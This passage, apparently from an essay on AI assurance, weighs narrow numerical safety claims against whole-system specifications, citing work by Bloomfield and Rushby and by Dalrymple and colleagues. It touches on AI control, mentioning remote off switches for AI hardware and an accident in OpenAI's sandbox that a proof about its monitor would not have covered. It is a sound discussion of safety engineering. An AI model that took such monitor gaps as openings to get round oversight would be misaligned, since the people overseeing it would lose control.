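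Other engineers would give numbers only for narrow claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want assurance to focus on "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) restricts numerical assurance to requirements that people can reasonably quantify, such as the accuracy of a sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues have larger ambitions, but they also recommend starting with modest targets, such as a remote off switch for AI hardware or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

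A narrow claim can be true and still not cover the accident that happens, as would have been the case with a proof about the monitor in OpenAI's sandbox. One remedy is a narrow claim about the whole system instead of one component. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even where they cannot define correct behaviour for the part that recognises objects. "The car does not hit anyone" is a short specification that few people would dispute. But proving it requires a model of everyone else on the road, so most of the doubt is then about the world model instead of the specification.
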